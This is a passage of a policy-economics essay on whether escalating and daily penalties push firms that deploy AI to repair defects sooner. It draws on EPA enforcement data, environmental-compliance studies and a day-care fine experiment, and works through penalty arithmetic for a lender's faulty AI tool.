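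The penalty section does not define "subsequent." Suppose a developer fails to report ten incidents before the state brings its first case. If every violation after the first counts as subsequent, the maximum penalty is $28 million. If a court must first have found an earlier violation, the maximum is $10 million. Only the second reading gives a firm a new reason to change its behavior after it loses a case.

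Suppose a firm has a 2% chance of a sanction for its next violation. The maximum penalty adds at most $20,000 to its expected costs before any finding against it, and at most $60,000 afterwards. A $40,000 precaution that prevents the violation becomes worthwhile only after the first finding, unless the firm already cares enough about keeping a clean record. Escalation therefore works best on firms that expect to face the same duty many times and believe the regulator will keep watching. It has little effect on a firm that plans to stop using AI, or whose next violation nobody is likely to notice.

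The higher later penalties also give a firm more reason to fight the first finding. Let w be the chance that contesting it succeeds, F₁ the first penalty, E the extra amount that the finding would add to later penalties and L the legal cost. The firm contests if

w·(F₁ + E) > L.

If penalties don't escalate, a firm facing a first penalty of $1 million and legal costs of $500,000 contests the penalty only if its chance of winning is above 50%. If the firm expects to pay for one more violation, and escalation raises that penalty from $1 million to $3 million, then E, the extra amount it expects to pay, is $2 million, and it contests at any chance above about 17%. Large firms with many AI systems expect more violations, so they have the most reason to contest.

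A regulator can avoid some of these disputes by settling without an admission. But if a settlement doesn't count as a first violation, a firm can settle repeatedly and never reach the higher rate. If it does count, as under New York City's schedule for hiring tools, the firm has more reason to go to court.

Warning letters are a cheaper way to start escalating penalties. Connecticut requires firms to notify people of a data breach within 60 days of discovering it, and in 2025 its attorney general sent 63 warning letters about late notices. The Connecticut Attorney General says a firm that receives a letter and is late again may face a higher penalty for a willful violation. Because the letter costs the firm nothing at the time, the firm has less reason to fight it than a $1 million penalty, but the letter makes it hard to believe the firm if it later claims it didn't know about the requirement.

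The state's settlements over late notices give firms a less consistent signal. Nextiva, an internet telephone company, took almost four years to notify people after a breach and settled for $15,000 in 2024, while Omni Healthcare took more than 14 months to tell the state about a breach and settled for $105,000 in 2025, according to the Connecticut Attorney General. Omni's larger payment may reflect a tougher policy or the sensitivity of the data that hackers took. A firm comparing the two settlements would find little evidence that delaying notice by another year increases the payment.

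## Evidence on delay from environmental law and experiments

AI and privacy settlements are still too few to show whether firms repair defects sooner when a penalty grows over time. US environmental law offers better evidence because its statutes have allowed daily penalties for decades, and regulators keep records of inspections, violations and fines at thousands of plants. Experiments add some evidence on how people respond to particular kinds of fine.

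### What a firm gains by waiting

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses the term "economic benefit of noncompliance" for the money a firm saves by breaking a rule. Much of this benefit comes from postponing an expense, the same gain that makes waiting attractive in the delay rule. Under EPA policy, a penalty for air pollution should at least remove this benefit.

Atkinson (2023) describes in *Profiting from Pollution* how the agency's computer program, BEN, calculates the benefit. Suppose a plant should have installed equipment in 2000 but installed it in 2010, for $1 million.

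1. BEN uses an index of construction costs to estimate what the equipment would have cost in 2000: $708,192.
2. It works out how much the firm would have had to invest in 2000 to have $1 million in 2010. At the average cost of capital, about 9% a year, the answer is $426,003.
3. The difference, $282,189, is the benefit in 2000.
4. Invested at the same cost of capital until 2010, that benefit grows to $662,270.

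Write C for the eventual cost, r for the yearly cost of capital, i for the yearly rise in construction costs and T for the years of delay. The four steps then reduce to

C·[((1 + r)/(1 + i))ᵀ − 1].

Rising construction costs reduce the gain from waiting, because the firm pays more when it complies later. In the example, the net gain is about 5% a year, which is also the EPA's rule of thumb for simple cases.

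The EPA adds a second amount for the gravity of the violation, based on factors such as harm, toxicity and duration. The part for duration grows slowly, from $5,000 for a violation of one month to $15,000 for one year and $25,000 for two.

Like a fine based on a firm's gains, a penalty that only removed the benefit would ignore the number of victims and would deter only if a sanction were certain. The lender saves about $25,000 by postponing a $200,000 repair for a second year. If it were certain to pay back that $25,000, plus another $10,000 for the longer violation, it would make the repair. With a 2% chance of a sanction, those two amounts add only about $700 to its expected penalty, so it waits.

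### Violations that paid

Atkinson repeated the BEN calculation for federal court cases against power plants, refineries and other fixed sources of air pollution, using complaints filed by 2019. The EPA's database gives the penalty and the estimated cost of compliance, but not when each violation began and ended. Atkinson therefore counted only the time from the EPA's referral of a case to the Justice Department until the complaint was filed in court, usually together with a settlement. This period averaged 2.7 years. The real delays were longer, so the estimated benefits are probably too low.

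In 36% of the cases, the firm's benefit still exceeded its penalty. Penalties totalled $961 million, including state fines and the cost of environmental projects that firms agreed to carry out, while the benefits totalled $4.15 billion. Penalties would have had to be 4.3 times as high to equal the benefits.

Large violations were much more profitable than small ones. Penalties generally exceeded the benefit when the benefit was below about $706,000. But among the quarter of cases with the highest compliance costs, the median benefit was 6.3 times the penalty, and among the top tenth it was 7.9 times. Even if the EPA had overstated every compliance cost tenfold, 15% of the violations would still have been profitable.

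These figures cover only firms that the government caught, so they understate how often a firm could expect to gain by waiting. The median benefit was $130,000 and the median penalty was $400,000. A firm with that benefit and that penalty would lose money if caught, but it would expect to profit from waiting if the chance of a penalty were below about a third.

The case of the copper company ASARCO shows how far a penalty can fall below the daily maximum. Its smelter in Hayden, Arizona, had been violating a rule on hazardous air pollutants since June 2005. In a 2015 settlement, ASARCO agreed to spend an estimated $150 million on compliance and $9 million on local projects such as paving a road, and to pay a $4.5 million penalty. Atkinson estimates that the delay from 2011 to 2015 alone saved ASARCO about $33 million, which is about $19 million more than the penalty and local projects combined.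 The benefit may have reached $185 million if the delay is counted from 2005 until the smelter fully complied in 2019, using the final compliance cost of $229 million.

The statute allowed penalties of $32,500 a day, and later $37,500, which would have totaled about $139 million by the date of the settlement. By the EPA's rule of thumb, postponing a $150 million expense was worth about $20,500 a day at first, so the full daily rate would have made delay unprofitable if ASARCO had expected to pay it. The actual penalty came to about $1,200 per day of violation up to the settlement, or about $3,600 with the local projects included.

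Atkinson's data therefore test the rate that firms actually pay for delay, which was too low for large violations. They don't show that firms delayed because the rate was low. Some firms may not have known that they were breaking a rule, and the study has no comparison group of firms that faced higher penalties.

Officials may have had good reasons to settle for small penalties. Atkinson suggests that the agency has limited resources and that a firm is more likely to fight a large penalty in court, which would prolong the pollution. The average settlement of a profitable violation reduced the social cost of pollution by an estimated $67 million to $346 million a year, so stopping the pollution a year earlier could be worth far more than a larger fine. But a firm that expects a small penalty has less reason to comply before the agency acts. The most profitable violations were also usually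 the most polluting, so the incentive to comply was weakest where delay did the most damage.

### Higher penalties for plants that do not repair

Atkinson's results concern the average amount firms paid for delay. A regulator can also penalize delay more heavily for firms that leave a known problem unrepaired. For example, the EPA places some plants in a "high priority violator" category, where they face more inspections and higher fines until they resolve their violations.

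Blundell and colleagues describe a Texas oil refinery that entered this category in 2011, after it leaked benzene because somebody closed a valve that should have stayed open. When it had another small release in 2012, similar to earlier ones, the regulator doubled the fine. The refinery left the category in 2013 after investing twice in pollution controls.

In *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) estimated the value of escalating penalties by modeling plants' quarterly decisions on whether to invest in pollution controls. They fitted the model to more than 2.3 million plant-quarter records of inspections, fines, violations and investments from 2007 to 2013, then simulated other penalty rules. In the simulations, pollution damage would have been 164% higher if all violators had faced the same fines, with total fines unchanged. Keeping damage unchanged without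 escalation would have required 519% more in fines.

Escalation works in the model because most plants make repairs before they reach the high fines. The threat of those fines places little burden on the regulator, and a plant can fix its first violation before paying much. Steeper escalation than the EPA's would have had only a small further effect. In a 2019 draft, the economists also simulated fines proportional to the damage from each plant's pollution. When they scaled those fines to leave total damage unchanged, average fines were 413% higher than under the existing system. A penalty that closely tracks harm can therefore still be an inefficient way to get repairs made, at least if imposing fines is a burden on regulators.

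The study tests a penalty rate that rises with a firm's history, combined with an end date the firm controls. In the draft's simpler model, high-priority status cost a plant as much as a fine of $10,900 a quarter, not counting any actual fines. A similar status would be enough to make the lender act, because the lender saves about $6,000 a quarter by postponing a $200,000 repair and the cost of the status would be certain. But the status would begin only after the regulator had found the defect.

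These percentages come from simulations, and no regulator has tried the alternatives on these plants. The model assumes that plants correctly anticipate how regulators will behave, and it keeps inspection policy fixed when fines change. Most of the observations also lack detailed pollution data. The direction of the result is more credible than its exact size.

### Frequent violators of the Clean Water Act

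Shimshack and Ward reached a less favourable conclusion about escalation. They studied serious water pollution violations at 1,001 large industrial plants in 29 states between 2000 and 2006. They called a plant a frequent violator if it had at least four months of serious violations over a period slightly longer than those years. They measured the threat a plant faced by the fines its state had recently imposed on other plants, because a plant's own fines partly reflect its own conduct.

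| | Frequent violators | Infrequent violators |
|---|---|---|
| Average fine per violation | $3,076 | $498 |
| Chance of a violation in a month | 13.07% | 0.41% |
| Estimated response to a higher expected fine | 0.0115 | 0.00059 |

The last row shows that the same percentage increase in the expected fine prevents about 19 times as many violations at a frequent violator as at an infrequent one. But it also costs almost 200 times as much, because it applies to a fine six times as high and the regulator has to impose that fine 32 times as often. Dividing 200 by 19 gives the study's main result, which is that a little more enforcement prevents about ten times as many violations for the same cost when regulators direct it at infrequent violators, whom they seldom have to fine.

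Both studies examine penalties that rise with a firm's record. Blundell and colleagues compare the existing escalation with none at all, while Shimshack and Ward ask where a regulator should spend its next dollar. Some escalation can therefore be valuable even if more of it would be wasteful. Blundell and colleagues also measure damage rather than the number of violations, which is Shimshack and Ward's measure. A regulator worried about a few very harmful plants might reasonably watch them more closely than a count of violations would justify.

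The water study also assumes that regulators can observe violations at little cost. That is plausible for these plants, which must report their own discharges and face severe punishment for lying. An AI regulator that has to find violations itself might benefit more from concentrating on firms with a bad record.

### The chance of a fine and its size

In the delay rule, doubling the chance of a sanction has the same effect as doubling the amount that accrues each month. Environmental economists have tested whether firms respond equally to the two, and the results vary by method.

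Earnhart and Friesen (2023), in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, studied wastewater from US chemical plants. When fines were likely and large, raising either the likelihood or the size reduced pollution, and likelihood had the stronger effect. When fines were unlikely and small, raising either was followed by more pollution. The economists' explanation is that managers obey the law partly because they want to, and that a weak threat can damage this motive without creating enough fear to replace it.

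Sanctions often backfired in a 2014 draft of the study, which began with 508 large plants and data from 1995 to 2001. Earnhart and Friesen compared each plant's discharges with its legal limit and looked separately at sanctions against that plant and against others.

| Change | Share of observations where it reduced pollution | Share where it increased pollution |
|---|---|---|
| Plant's own sanctions more likely | 1% | 0% |
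| Plant's own sanctions larger | 0.4% | 98.6% |
| Other plants' sanctions more likely | 10% | 70% |
| Other plants' sanctions larger | 31% | 0% |

In the remaining observations, the effect was not statistically significant.

These results deserve caution because only one of the draft's three measures of enforcement produced significant effects. Where a plant or its peers had no recent sanctions, the economists substituted a very small number for zero so that they could take logarithms, and estimates for weak enforcement may be sensitive to that choice. The average plant also discharged 68.5% less than its limit, so an increase in pollution usually reduced the safety margin without causing a violation.

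Other methods gave different results. In *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment*, Earnhart and Friesen (2012) presented environmental managers with hypothetical scenarios and found that the managers were equally sensitive to the probability and the size of a fine. In *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, Friesen (2009) found in a laboratory experiment that increasing the size of a fine deterred more than an equivalent increase in its probability.

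These studies test the rate of a penalty and the chance of paying it, but not the effect of adding another day. Together they give no clear reason to weight the rate or the chance more heavily, so multiplying the two remains a reasonable first estimate of a firm's incentive. However, the evidence from chemical plants suggests that this estimate may fail for weak penalties. New York City's law on hiring tools, which combined modest fines with a low chance of review, is a possible example.

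### A small fine at a day-care center

A field experiment also found that a small penalty can backfire. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) observed ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centers closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay if a parent was late. After four weeks, six of the centers began fining parents who were at least ten minutes late 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child. They dropped the fine at the start of week 17. The other four centers never had a fine.

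The table gives the average number of late pick-ups per center each week.

| Weeks | Centers with the fine | Centers without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 5–16, during the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled and did not fall when the fine ended. The original contract did not mention any consequence for lateness, so a parent who was often late might have feared something serious, such as losing the child's place. Gneezy and Rustichini think that parents concluded from the small fine that nothing worse would happen. This would also explain why lateness rose gradually over several weeks, as parents tested how much lateness the center would tolerate, and why it stayed high after the fine ended.

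The fine was a small, flat penalty for each violation. A parent who was an hour late owed the same as one who was 15 minutes late, so staying away longer didn't increase the fine. But the researchers counted late pick-ups, not minutes, so the experiment doesn't show whether the flat amount made late parents stay away longer. It tests how people respond to the introduction of a small fine when they are certain that someone will notice the violation.

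A cap or a published schedule of small fines could have a similar effect on a deployer that had feared something worse. But a firm with lawyers probably knows more about its legal risks than a parent knew about how a day-care center would respond to lateness. The firm may also face lawsuits as well as the fine. Gneezy and Rustichini say that a very large fine would probably have stopped the lateness.

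A later survey did not reproduce the effect. *Is a Fine Still a Price?* (Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, 2020) found that fines reduced lateness in respondents' answers, and that lateness returned to its starting level once the fines ended. It found little sign that fines had displaced social motives. The original result could still be right, because people may not behave the way they say they would in a survey. But the original experiment had only six centers with a fine, so it is weak evidence for a general claim that small fines increase violations.

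### Rising and falling penalties

The EPA's approach raises the penalty for later violations. Anderson, DeAngelo and colleagues tested the opposite approach in an experiment, described in *Penalty Structures and Deterrence in a Two-Stage Model* (2017). In their model, a person can break a rule in two stages, and the fine for a second offence can be higher or lower than for the first. The model predicts that falling fines deter more than rising ones, and Anderson and colleagues report results consistent with that prediction.

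Suppose someone breaks the rule twice, with a 50% chance of being detected each time. They have a 75% chance of being detected at least once and a 25% chance of being detected twice, so they are three times as likely to receive a first fine as a second.

| Schedule | First fine | Second fine | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | $1,000 | $3,000 | $1,500 |
| Flat | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
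| Falling | $3,000 | $1,000 | $2,500 |

If the chance of detection is only 2%, the expected total fine is almost three times as high under the falling schedule as under the rising one. A low first fine makes it attractive to start breaking the rule and continue until someone notices.

But the comparison reverses after the first detection. If the chance of detection is 50%, another violation adds $1,500 to the expected penalty under the rising schedule and only $500 under the falling one. A rising schedule is therefore better at stopping a firm that the regulator has already caught, although a falling one is better at preventing a first violation.

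The right penalty schedule for a deployer depends on how the violation began. If a firm knows that it must send notices but skips them to save money, it resembles the offender in the model, who chooses to offend, and a high first penalty makes sense. A firm whose software has a defect that nobody had noticed is more like the Texas refinery, and a mild first response followed by rising penalties gives it a chance to fix the defect.

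Anderson and colleagues tested how the rate changes from one offence to the next, not from one day to the next. None of the studies described here compares a daily penalty with a lump sum of the same expected size, so the claim that daily growth speeds up repairs still depends mainly on theory.

### How AI deployment differs

AI defects are often cheaper to repair than a smelter, which should make firms more responsive to penalties. In Atkinson's cases, the benefit of delay was typically about 15% of the cost of compliance, and penalties generally exceeded the benefit when the benefit was below $706,000. That corresponds to a compliance cost of about $4.7 million, far more than a $200,000 software repair. If AI regulators imposed similar penalties, a deployer caught delaying a repair would usually lose money by having waited, and the main weakness in deterrence would be the low chance of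 being caught.

This reasoning fits one-time repairs best. If fixing a tool means paying people to review thousands of refusals every month, or giving up a profitable product, the savings from delay grow with the number of customers. In those cases, the large violations in Atkinson's study may be the better guide.

The number of victims can also grow faster than in a pollution case. A smelter's equipment limits how much it can emit in a day, while a firm can extend a faulty AI tool to all its customers at once. In 2.7 years, the time an air pollution case spent between referral and complaint, the lender would leave out 324,000 notices and wrongly refuse 648 people. Even if a regulator reconsidered the lender's status every quarter, as in the model of the EPA's enforcement, the lender would leave out 30,000 notices between decisions. But a software repair can stop new violations the day it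 goes live, whereas ASARCO needed almost four years after its settlement to finish its work.

Record-keeping may be the largest difference between water polluters and AI deployers. Large plants must measure their wastewater and report it to the regulator, usually every month. Earnhart and Friesen's data lacked discharge measurements for less than 1% of observations. A deployer's logs can be even more complete, but it may have kept none. Outsiders can't measure loan refusals the way an inspector can sample a river. The findings on water pollution therefore apply best to deployers that must keep complete records and report from them. For a deployer without logs, the chance of a sanction may be so low that changing the daily penalty rate has little effect.
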